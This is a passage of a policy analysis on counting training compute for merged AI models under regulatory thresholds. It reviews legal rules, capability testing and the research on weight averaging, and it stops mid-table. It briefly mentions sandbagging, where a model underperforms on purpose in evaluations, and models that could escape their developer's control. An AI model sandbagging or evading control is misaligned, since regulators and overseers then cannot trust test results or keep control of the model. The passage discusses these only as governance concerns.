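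Small models can also reach the limit if each parent's full compute is counted, because merging two models of the same size and history then doubles the total. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. An average of two fine-tuned copies counts as 1.44 × 10^24, which is above the limit in the MIRI draft. If people keep merging the results in pairs, the fourth generation combines sixteen fine-tuned copies and counts as 1.15 × 10^25. If each copy were fine-tuned on a billion tokens, the fine-tuning would have added less than 8 × 10^20 FLOP in all, and counting the shared training only once would still give about 7.2 × 10^23.

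The difference between these totals has legal consequences for an open developer who does count as a provider. Hugging Face notes that the AI Act excuses open models from part of the documentation required of other general-purpose models, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and EU guidance on product law suggests that occasional releases by hobbyists are not commercial activity. Neither protection covers a small company that offers merged models as part of its business. If such a company were the provider of the merged 70-billion-parameter model, counting the parents' full compute would move it from the lightest duties to the heaviest.

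In 2023, before the Commission wrote its guidelines, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, and other open-source organisations commented on the proposed AI Act. They stressed that others can fine-tune an open model at a fraction of the initial training cost, and they expected this to increase competition and give developers tools better suited to their needs. The comments predate the argument over counting merged models, but they support both sides of it. Fine-tuning is only this cheap because somebody else paid for the original run, which is why defenders of a summed-parent rule want to include that run.

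### Narrower exemptions

Counting each training run only once removes most of the overbreadth, at least for merges within one family of models. The total for the 70-billion-parameter example falls from 1.26 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and merging its descendants again hardly changes it. At a billion tokens per fine-tuned copy, the lineage would need about 8,800 copies to reach 10^25 FLOP, so realistically only substantial further training or a parent from another family would bring it that high.

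It offers much less help under a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter base model alone took more than six times that amount, so every model made from it would be over the limit. If a treaty lets people keep using such models, as the MIRI draft does, it can hardly apply a lineage total to models built from them. The treaty needs a separate limit on additions, like the draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that cap would allow fine-tuning on about 240 billion tokens.

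A treaty could also exempt small additions under a summed-parent rule. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the 15 per cent allowance that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for fine-tuning comes to about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than hobbyists use. But the treaty would have to apply one allowance to the whole lineage. If every parent had its own, a developer could fine-tune ten copies, each with 14 per cent of the original compute, and then merge them. None of the 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP of additional training would count, even though it exceeds the compute used in the original run.

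Even a small amount of added compute can change what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test results for Flan, Bloomz and Minerva, three families of fine-tuned models from 2021 and 2022. Fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute in every case, but could make a marked difference, especially on narrow tasks such as the mathematics problems Google trained Minerva to solve. They note the general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. A 15 per cent exemption is therefore easier to defend in a rule about general capability than in one about a specific dangerous skill.

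Lawmakers could instead place duties only on large developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue test. This spares hobbyists however the compute in merged models is counted, but a small developer could still make a dangerous model out of large ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper on people who modify existing models, accepts that they can improve a model's abilities or damage its safeguards, and that this can make rules on the original developer ineffective. But regulating them directly may be impractical and stifle innovation, because they are so numerous and varied. One alternative the paper considers is requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes users can make. Developers have few ways to do this once anyone can download the weights.

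### What an added-compute rule leaves open

The simplest way for a developer to get around an added-compute rule is to train one model in as many rounds as it likes, keeping each round below the threshold. This requires no merging. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out a similar loophole in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

How much of this a rule prevents depends on whether it counts added compute per run or per person. The table below applies both methods to four merges and also shows the count from summing the parent models' compute. Each 30-billion-parameter model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just under the limit in the MIRI draft.

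| Parents of the merged model | Whole parents | Once-only count | Largest single run | Used by the person who merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lightly fine-tuned copies of one 70-billion-parameter model, downloaded | 1.26 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 10^11 |
| Two unrelated 70-billion-parameter models, downloaded | 1.26 × 10^25 | 1.26 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 10^11 |
| Ten unrelated 30-billion-parameter models, all trained by the person who merges them | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
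| Ten unrelated 30-billion-parameter models, downloaded from ten developers | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 | about 3 × 10^11 |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run permits a merge of ten models whether one developer trained all ten or someone else downloaded them. If the treaty instead limits the total compute that one person uses to train a model's parents, it stops the developer who trained all ten, while someone who only downloads and averages models has nothing to report. This is the best version of the added-compute rule. It still holds people responsible for what they themselves have done, and it closes the most obvious loophole. It is harder to monitor, however, because inspectors must connect ten runs that may have taken place months apart in different data centres.

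Counting only newly added compute still permits the merge of ten models from ten developers. If the developers planned the merge together, wording like SB 1047's on groups "acting in concert" would let a regulator add up their compute, but only if it could prove the plan. If they released their models independently and a stranger combined them, there would be no plan to prove. The once-only count includes all ten models, but it also puts an average of two unrelated 70-billion-parameter models over the European threshold, even if the average is worse than either parent. The once-only count is therefore preferable here only if merging unrelated models produces a model stronger than the originals.

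## The case for testing the merged model instead of counting

A regulator can test a merged model to find out whether merging has made it stronger. Critics of compute thresholds want regulation of all AI models to depend on capability, because the compute a developer used is a poor guide to what a model can do and a worse one to the harm it could cause. Merged models are a good example, because summing the parents' compute gives a merge of ten near-duplicates the same total as a merge of ten models with quite different skills, and counting only added compute gives every merge made by plain averaging a total close to zero.

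### What compute counts miss

Sara Hooker made the general argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), when she led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI chips, repeats her judgement that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

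Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Developers can make a model more capable without extra compute, for example by removing duplicates from its training data or choosing a better architecture. Risk also depends on the contents of the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. As evidence, Cohere lists small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments choose which models to scrutinise, and two of the successful small models on its list are its own. It also compares the models by size alone, but compute depends on both size and the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

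A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter gave more direct evidence. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to work on each answer. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used in pre-training, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and Epoch AI is guessing that o1-high was built on GPT-4o.

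If operations differ this much in value, a sum of parent compute can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. It gives one parent's reasoning training the same weight as another parent's second pass over familiar text. Epoch AI also points out that tools such as web search improve a model's results without any training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a 2025 paper, warns that compute spent on answering could lift a model below a threshold to the level of models above it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times the usual compute per request can typically replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. This complicates testing too, because testers have to decide how long a merged model may think and which tools it may use.

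Harned, a lawyer, applied the argument to merging in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* while California was still debating SB 1047. He warned that merging could make a model's training compute harder to determine and produce a model better than the sum of its parts. He also described a "mixture of agents", in which language models receive each other's answers along with the user's question. Six open models combined in this way beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that approximates which chat answers people prefer. That result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities. Like an ensemble, a mixture of agents has no merged weights to assign compute to, but a tester could examine the whole system.

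### Writing capability into law

A legislature can set a threshold by performance and use compute only to specify the level. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft would have used common benchmarks of general performance to make the comparison. Because it compared models to those trained in 2024, a developer could not have escaped coverage by using better algorithms to reach the same performance with less compute.

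The legislature dropped this performance-equivalence clause from the final bill. The clause was an imperfect fit for merged models because it still applied to models "trained" with enough compute, and a developer could argue that averaging is not training. A treaty could avoid this problem by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to reach the stated performance, however it was made. That wording would let a regulator act before anyone had tested the model, but only if someone could predict the result of the merge. General benchmarks could also miss a model that was dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest.

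When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computations or on a system's actual risks. SB 53 still kept compute as its measure.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models in capability, but its provider can rebut that presumption. The European Commission expects the standard for the most advanced models to change as capabilities increase, so a merged model made from old parents could exceed the threshold and still have a good case for exemption. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

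The rebuttal does not fully correct overcounting, however, because the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold when it judges the provider's arguments. If the total counts a shared ancestor's compute several times, the inflated figure first triggers the presumption and then weakens the provider's attempt to rebut it. A provider whose rebuttal succeeds must also notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, as they might after another merge.

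The Commission can designate a strong merged model below the threshold if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's parameter count, data quality, number of users and capabilities. The provider's extra duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it can request a reassessment after six months.

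Designation is slower than a compute trigger because the Commission must first find the model. The AI Act imposes the same duties on any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But under the 2025 guidelines, providers must notify the Commission only on the basis of a model's compute, until the Commission adopts other criteria. The provider of a highly capable model made by averaging small ones could therefore owe all these duties without the Commission knowing that the model exists.

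### Multiplying the count by a recovery ratio

A discounted sum would combine counting with testing by reducing the parents' compute to the share that the merged model makes use of:

discounted total = recovery ratio × once-only count

The idea resembles the lower thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for distillation and expansion. For the ten unrelated models of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, a ratio of 0.1 gives a discounted total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit in the MIRI draft. A ratio of 0.5 gives a discounted total of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the limit.

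The recovery ratio has the once-only count in its denominator, so if a regulator measures the ratio on the merged model, the count cancels out of the formula. The result is the compute of a single run that would match the model, which is a capability test expressed in FLOP. The parents' compute affects the result only if the regulator sets a ratio in advance for a whole class of merges, such as averages of models with a common ancestor. A developer could then calculate the discounted total before merging.

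To set such a ratio, a regulator would have to make or collect a sample of merges from the class, add up the compute in each lineage and test the results. It would also need single runs of different sizes for comparison. Under a treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could train larger reference models without an exemption, so the regulator would otherwise have to extrapolate from smaller runs or use older models trained on different data. It would then have to choose between the average ratio and a high one. An average would understate the merges that matter most, because developers pick their best recipe, while a high ratio would overstate ordinary merges.

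Near the limit, the measurement would have to be very precise. The merge of ten models crosses the 10^24 FLOP limit when it performs as well as a model trained with 11 per cent more compute than one parent. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, that extra compute lowers the loss by only about 1.6 per cent, less than the 2 per cent they consider reliably detectable. A regulator could tell a ratio of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but could not confidently tell whether a merge was just over the limit.

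In 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler advised regulators not to use a related measure, effective compute, yet. It adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. Researchers had not agreed on how to measure performance, or whether to do so before or after fine-tuning. Loss changes smoothly with compute but may not reflect a model's effects in the world. Benchmark scores are closer to those effects, though they can jump suddenly. A discounted sum would have the same difficulties, and a regulator would need to update the sum's ratios whenever merging methods improved.

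### Whether a test comes too late

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main reason for limiting compute instead, which is that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. If the model is dangerous enough, nobody may be able to contain it by then. MIRI adds that people are less likely to accidentally exceed a compute limit than a capability limit.

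Testing has weaknesses even when there is time for it. Heim and Koessler note that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that small changes to a prompt's wording can alter the result. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

How much MIRI's objection matters depends on the danger a rule is meant to prevent. If the danger is that criminals will use a model to write malware, a developer can test the model privately and withhold it if it fails. But testing a system that could escape its developer's control already exposes people to that danger. MIRI is concerned with loss of control, and it admits that its 10^24 limit is itself a gamble because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take.

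Regulators can learn more before a merge than before a single large training run, because the parent models already exist and can be tested. Testing each parent shows how close the strongest comes to a dangerous level. Those results are informative about the merged model as long as merging adds little that no parent could do, but a combination of skills could still surprise regulators.

Nobody can test every possible merge beforehand. Ten compatible models can be averaged in equal proportions in 1,013 ways, and in unlimited ways if the proportions vary. The result can also follow soon after the decision to merge. Two models with 70 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, fill 280 gigabytes, and their average fills another 140. A computer that reads and writes 3 gigabytes a second can move all this data in under two and a half minutes. A duty to test before merging, or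 before using the merged model, therefore works only if whoever merges the models reports it or the regulator learns of it in some other way.

But a summed-parent rule has the same gap, because averaging uses too little compute for inspectors to notice. Counting still has one advantage, which is that someone who can look up the parents' compute knows beforehand whether the merge is legal. Under a capability limit, a hobbyist could break the rule without knowing it until the tests came back.

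A regulator could partly solve the problem by testing earlier, before a developer releases a potential parent's weights. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model and apply other enhancements to bring out its full abilities. Evaluators could also merge it with compatible open models and test the best merged models. This would warn regulators while they could still prevent the release, but it would not cover merges with models that appear later.

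### Letting compute trigger the test

Heim and Koessler think Hooker overlooks what thresholds are good for. They would use compute only to trigger scrutiny, and base the required safeguards on evaluations and risk assessments. A developer may have to take precautions as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but should be able to drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Epoch AI, despite its criticism, also thinks compute can help choose which models to scrutinise.

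This division of labour suits merged models because it makes overcounting less harmful. If the once-only count puts a weak averaged model above the threshold, the developer has to arrange a test but does not lose the model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds similarly. It argues that when crossing a threshold only means registering a model, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork, and that compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate risks well themselves.

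Costs rise if every merge above the threshold needs a full evaluation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. With the once-only count, many merges within one family would not need evaluation. Costs could fall further under Heim and Koessler's suggestion to retest enhanced versions of a model only periodically or when they amount to a new model family. A regulator could treat a merge within one family as an enhanced version and a merge across families as a new model.

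The MIRI draft could include such a trigger and keep its ban on large runs. Its technical body can already require tests of finished models, so the drafters would need to add a duty to report any merge whose once-only count exceeds a set figure and to keep the model offline until testing is complete. MIRI could still object that a test may miss a dangerous ability. A treaty might therefore set a second, higher count above which merged models are banned whatever their test results.

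## Whether models must share an ancestor to be merged

In the running example, a developer trains ten models in ten separate runs and then averages them. If each run started from its own random weights, the average would almost certainly be useless, however good the ten models were. Plain averaging normally works only for models that descend from the same partly trained model. Developers can combine unrelated models in other ways, but these require extra training or more computation every time someone uses the result.

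### Why plain averaging fails

A hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on through an outgoing weight. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and the second has −1. Both have an outgoing weight of 1, so the network computes the absolute value of x:

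f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

Swapping the two units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still |x|, because the order of the two terms doesn't affect their sum. If a developer averages the swapped and unswapped versions, both incoming weights become (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input, even though both original networks compute |x|.

This property, called permutation symmetry, holds for the hidden units of any ordinary layer. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 possible orders, and chance events early in training largely determine which one a run reaches. Two runs from different random starts can therefore learn much the same things but almost never store them in the same positions.

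Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it along the straight line between two sets of weights, A and B. Each point on the line is a mixture λA + (1 − λ)B, and λ = 1/2 is the plain average. If L is the loss, then:

barrier(A, B) = maximum over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B)]

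The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the weighted mean of the parents' losses. Suppose the two-unit network should output |x|, the test inputs are 1 and −1, and the loss is the squared error. Both versions have a loss of 0. A mixture of them outputs |2λ − 1| × |x|, so its loss is (1 − |2λ − 1|)^2. This is 0.25 at λ = 1/4 and peaks at 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. Researchers call two equally good models linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. Averaging such models does no harm, but the average may be no better than either parent.

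Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have further symmetries. Their attention layers compare tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and only the product of the two affects the comparison. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show how this can make averaging fail. If one copy of a model has its queries multiplied by 10 and its keys divided by 10, it behaves exactly like the original. But averaging the two copies gives queries 5.5 times and keys 0.55 times the original size. Their product, which sets the attention scores, is then about three times too large, and reordering units cannot correct it.

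### How long the parents must train together

Two copies of one network start with their units in the same order, so the question is how early in training they can be separated and still be merged. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies on the data in different random orders. They measured the barrier between the finished networks. Copies of standard image classifiers could be averaged if they were made after an early point in training, but usually not if they were made at the random starting point.

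Those copies trained on the same data, but the parents of a merged model often train on different data. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of Branch-Train-MiX, is therefore a closer test. The developers trained a seed model on mixed text, made eight copies and trained each on one domain, such as court opinions. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the share that went to the seed. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

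With no seed phase, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands. All eight experts had started from the same random weights, so a shared ancestor was not enough unless it had already had some training. The experts themselves were sound, since an ensemble of the smallest ones, also trained without a seed phase, reached a perplexity of 18.2 on the training domains, compared with 19.9 for a single model trained with the same compute.

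Averaging became possible when half the training went to the seed, though the results depended heavily on the proportions of the mix:

| Perplexity on the eight training domains | 125 million parameters | 350 million | 750 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, same training compute | 19.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the experts | 47.4 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Average weighted separately for each domain | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
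| Ensemble of the experts | 17.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

The weighted averages look good partly because Li and colleagues reweighted the experts for each test domain, favouring the most relevant ones. The equal average is a single model for all eight domains, and it did worse than ordinary training at every size.

Averaged models performed best when the seed model took up about 60 to 70 per cent of the training. On unfamiliar domains, the smallest models needed a seed share of about 60 per cent, while the next size up needed only about 40 per cent. Results from two small sizes are not enough to predict the share that a model a thousand times larger would need.

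If averaging large models requires a similar share of compute to be spent on the seed, a limit on each model's cumulative compute would restrict averaging quite tightly. Suppose half the total compute goes to the seed and the rest is split evenly among eight experts. Each expert's cumulative compute is then 56.25 per cent of the total, with 50 per cent from the seed and 6.25 per cent from its own training. If no expert may exceed 10^24 FLOP, the whole lineage can use at most 10^24 ÷ 0.5625, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An added-compute rule would allow 10^24 FLOP for the seed and another 10^24 for each of the eight copies, or 9 × 10^24 in all. The seed's share would then be 11 per cent, far below the share at which averaging worked best in these experiments.

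Community merges avoid this difficulty because their models share a base that typically accounts for nearly all of their compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also reports that fine-tuned models merge considerably better than independently trained ones.

### Aligning unrelated networks before averaging

Reordering a network's units does not change its behaviour, so a developer could reorder one parent's units to match the other's and then average the two networks. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents several algorithms for this. One of them, weight matching, runs in seconds and looks for the order that makes the second network's weights as similar as possible to the first's. It removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets (a family of image classifiers) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

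However, the networks had to be unusually wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method needed a ResNet-20 with 32 times the normal width. Widening two neighbouring layers 32-fold multiplies the number of weights between them by 1,024 and increases the compute for each training example by roughly the same factor, so it would not help anyone stay under a compute limit.

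Ito and colleagues also found that very wide image classifiers can be merged without reordering, by averaging their weights and rescaling the outputs. Each parent's weights barely respond to the other's signals, so the merged network carries out both computations side by side and behaves like an ensemble. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) then searched for orders that reduce this interference in narrower networks. In their test of VGG-11, an image classifier, at its normal width on CIFAR-10, the parents averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy. A plain average of their weights reached 60.9 per cent, weight matching 80.4 per cent and the new method 87.1 per cent. This weakens the objection about width, but only for small image classifiers. The researchers leave language models to future work.

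Optimal-transport fusion, which Singh and Jaggi introduced in 2020, can match a unit to a weighted mixture of several others rather than to exactly one. It chooses the mixtures that make the overall mismatch smallest. Later researchers adapted it to the attention layers of transformers, and others matched units in BERT language models by how closely their activity correlated. Theus and colleagues report that both approaches lowered the barrier without removing it.

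Aligning several models is harder than aligning two. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) found in *C²M³* that matching models pair by pair can be inconsistent. If someone uses *Git Re-Basin* to match a first model to a second, the second to a third, and the third back to the first, the units don't return to their original order. Their method matches all the models together so that the matches agree.

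### Results on language models

The best direct evidence on language models comes from Theus and colleagues, who trained two small GPT-2-style models from different random starts. Each had six layers, 512 dimensions and, by a rough count, 45 million parameters. To align the models, the researchers allowed rotations of the main signal that runs through a transformer as well as reordering of units. In their strongest method, they trained the alignment itself to reduce the merged model's loss. The last column below gives the factor by which each barrier raises perplexity, assuming the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual.

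| Method | Loss barrier | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 | about 77 times |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | about 4.8 times |
| Trained alignment | 0.41 | about 1.5 times |

Trained alignment eliminated the barrier for small image transformers, but the language models still lost a good deal of performance when merged. Both language models had also trained on the same collection of books, so even with no barrier, their average would have been only about as good as either parent.

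Training the alignment took a quarter of a pass through the data, compared with five passes for each parent. Nobody has shown that the method works on 30-billion-parameter models, but if the same share were enough for a pair of them, alignment would take about a twentieth of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4.5 × 10^22, which is above the MIRI draft's 10^22 reporting line. Alignment would probably count as a training run because, unlike plain averaging, it adjusts numbers by a gradient-based method.

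Experiments with larger models have involved a more limited kind of transfer. In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) used optimal transport to insert parts of models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters into models with about 1 billion. They changed only the most active units of the small model, and got the best results when they gave the large model a weight of about 5 to 15 per cent. Scores on a test of school and general knowledge in Malay rose by between 2 and 4 percentage points without further training. With further training, using a 32-billion-parameter source instead of a 1-billion-parameter one improved results by at most 1.5 points, so the small model seems to have gained very little from the larger source's extra compute. Many of the pairs also came from the Llama family, which makes them a weaker test of whether models without a shared ancestor can be merged.

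In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) regard direct averaging across families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral as ill-posed, because the parameters of one have no natural counterparts in another. They instead trained a separate network to translate adapters, small sets of weights added during fine-tuning, from Qwen to Llama. The resulting model averaged 71.4 out of 100 on tasks such as picking out names in a text, compared with 78.4 for Llama models fine-tuned directly for each task.

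### Combinations that need no common ancestor

An ensemble doesn't change any model's weights, but its members need comparable outputs. If their tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) differ, the operator must match the tokens in one vocabulary to those in another before combining probabilities. Methods for this exist but can work poorly. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, two such ensembles averaged only about 41 and 42 on the same tasks.

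Distillation also works across families. FuseLLM, a method that trains one model on the token probabilities of several others, scored 63.2 in that comparison. *NinaXander* (2026), a study of joining models from different families, notes that FuseLLM still requires aligning tokens between vocabularies and training the target model further. Training the student only on the teachers' written answers avoids the alignment, since any tokenizer can process text.

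Unrelated models can also supply the experts in an MoE network, but a router alone cannot make them work together. Each expert receives the output of earlier layers and passes its own to later ones, so all the experts must represent information in the same way. *Symphony-MoE* (2025) describes reordering the units of separately pretrained models so that their representations match, while keeping the experts distinct. If the models' layers differ in size, the developer must add layers that translate between them and train these with the router.

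Some evidence suggests that such translation is feasible. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five independently trained models of different designs and found clear similarities in how they organise the same text. The researchers built a common space that carried over to ordinary English but failed on mathematical and logical notation. *NinaXander* goes further by connecting frozen parts of two model families through a translated space, without merging any weights.

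| Combination | Architecture | Tokenizer | Extra training | Models that run in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | may differ | shared, or mapped between vocabularies | none | all of them |
| Distillation | may differ | needs mapping only if the student copies probabilities | training the student | the student |
| MoE from unrelated models | matching layers, or added translation layers | one for the whole network | router and any translation layers, often the experts too | a few experts per token |

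### How far the rule holds

If a plain average of language models large enough to concern a treaty works well, it is reasonable to assume that the models share an ancestor. That ancestor must be partly trained, because Li and colleagues' experts started from the same random weights and still could not be averaged. The nearest exception in these studies is the pair of 45-million-parameter models, which needed a trained alignment and still lost quality. Sharing an ancestor does not guarantee that models will average well.

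Nearly every useful average combines models that share an ancestor, so adding up each parent's full training compute would count the ancestor's compute more than once. This strengthens the case for counting it only once. Shared ancestry may also help inspectors recognise a merge.

Writing the assumption that merged models must share an ancestor into a treaty's definition of merging would be a mistake, because it describes only what current methods can do, and methods for aligning unrelated models have improved quickly on small networks. A clause limited to models with a common ancestor would also miss ensembles, distillation and mixture-of-experts assemblies, which are the methods a developer with ten unrelated models would use.

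## How much capability averaging weights recovers

Averaging the weights of models that share a trained ancestor usually gives a working model, but it may be no better than its parents. Researchers compare the merged model with different baselines, which are easy to confuse. Some use the parents' average score, which is easy to beat when each parent is good at one subject and poor at the rest. Others use the best parent's score. The hardest test compares the merged model with a single model trained on all the parents' data with the same total compute. Researchers seldom make this last comparison, although it is the only one relevant to the recovery ratio.

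### The formulas

The uniform average of k parents with weights W_1 to W_k is:

W = (W_1 + W_2 + … + W_k) ÷ k

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged fine-tuned versions of one model and called the result a model soup. The average generalised better than single versions, according to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025). To make a greedy soup, a developer ranks the parent models by their scores on held-out data and starts with the best one. The developer then tries adding each of the others to the average, and keeps it only if the score does not fall. A greedy soup therefore cannot score below its best parent on that held-out data, so comparing the two is informative only on fresh data.

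Task arithmetic works with differences between models. The developer subtracts the weights of the common base model, W_0, from those of each parent, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made: Δ_i = W_i − W_0. The developer then adds these differences to the base, scaled by a factor λ:

W = W_0 + λ(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k)

If λ is 1/k, the result is the uniform average. A larger λ keeps more of each parent's changes but moves the weights further from the base, where the model may stop working well. Developers can also subtract a difference to weaken an unwanted ability.

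TIES and DARE edit the parents' changes before combining them, because those changes can conflict. TIES sets each parent's smallest changes to zero, calculates whether the parents on balance raised or lowered each parameter, and discards changes in the opposite direction. DARE discards a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected size of the update the same.

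The table below applies these methods to a toy model with three parameters and two parents. The TIES row keeps each parent's two largest changes and divides their sum by the number of parents, following the formula that Hitit and colleagues give. The DARE row uses p = 1/2 and shows one possible draw, in which parent A keeps its first two changes and parent B keeps only its third.

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
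|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Parent A | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Parent B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Uniform average | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| TIES | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| DARE | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the third parameter by 0.4 in parent A and raised it by 0.6 in parent B. These changes mostly cancel in the uniform average, while TIES keeps only B's. Averaging also shrinks changes that don't conflict. If fine-tuning changed a parameter in only one of ten parents, the average keeps a tenth of that change, which can weaken a skill that only that parent has.

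### Comparing merged models with their parents

Experiments with real models show this dilution. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged five specialists made from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The specialists had trained on mathematics, programming, several languages, safety and following instructions. They used task arithmetic and tested every combination of the five. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

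| Test | Average of the five parents | Best parent on that test | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.9 | 83.5 | 67.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 18.0 | 46.8 | 27.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 29.6 | 54.3 | 42.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 25.1 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.5 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests refused) | 47.6 | 81.6 | 42.8 |

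The merged model beat the average parent on most tests but fell well short of the best specialist on all except general knowledge. It did no better than the average parent at following instructions, and it refused fewer harmful requests. Merging fewer models preserved more of the parents' abilities. A merge of only the strongest mathematics parent and the strongest programming parent scored 80.4 per cent on GSM8K and 49.4 per cent on HumanEval+, in each case over 90 per cent of the relevant specialist's score.

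Merging produced a better general model than any of the parents. Averaged over the ten tests for which a higher score is better, the merged model scored about 46.8 per cent, while the best parent scored 42.2 per cent. But it lost much of what made the specialists valuable. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) likewise reports that merged models generally perform between their parents, although they sometimes encode grammar better than either one.

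Hitit and colleagues tested a less orderly case, closer to what hobbyists do. They took four open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, with overlapping or conflicting purposes. They merged random sets of 2 to 10 versions, as well as all 12, and averaged the results over 16 benchmarks.

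Only about a quarter of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than their own base model, and the average version scored 1.1 percentage points lower. The table shows the results of merging all 12.

| Method | Average change from the base model, in percentage points | Base models beaten, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | +1.02 | 4 |
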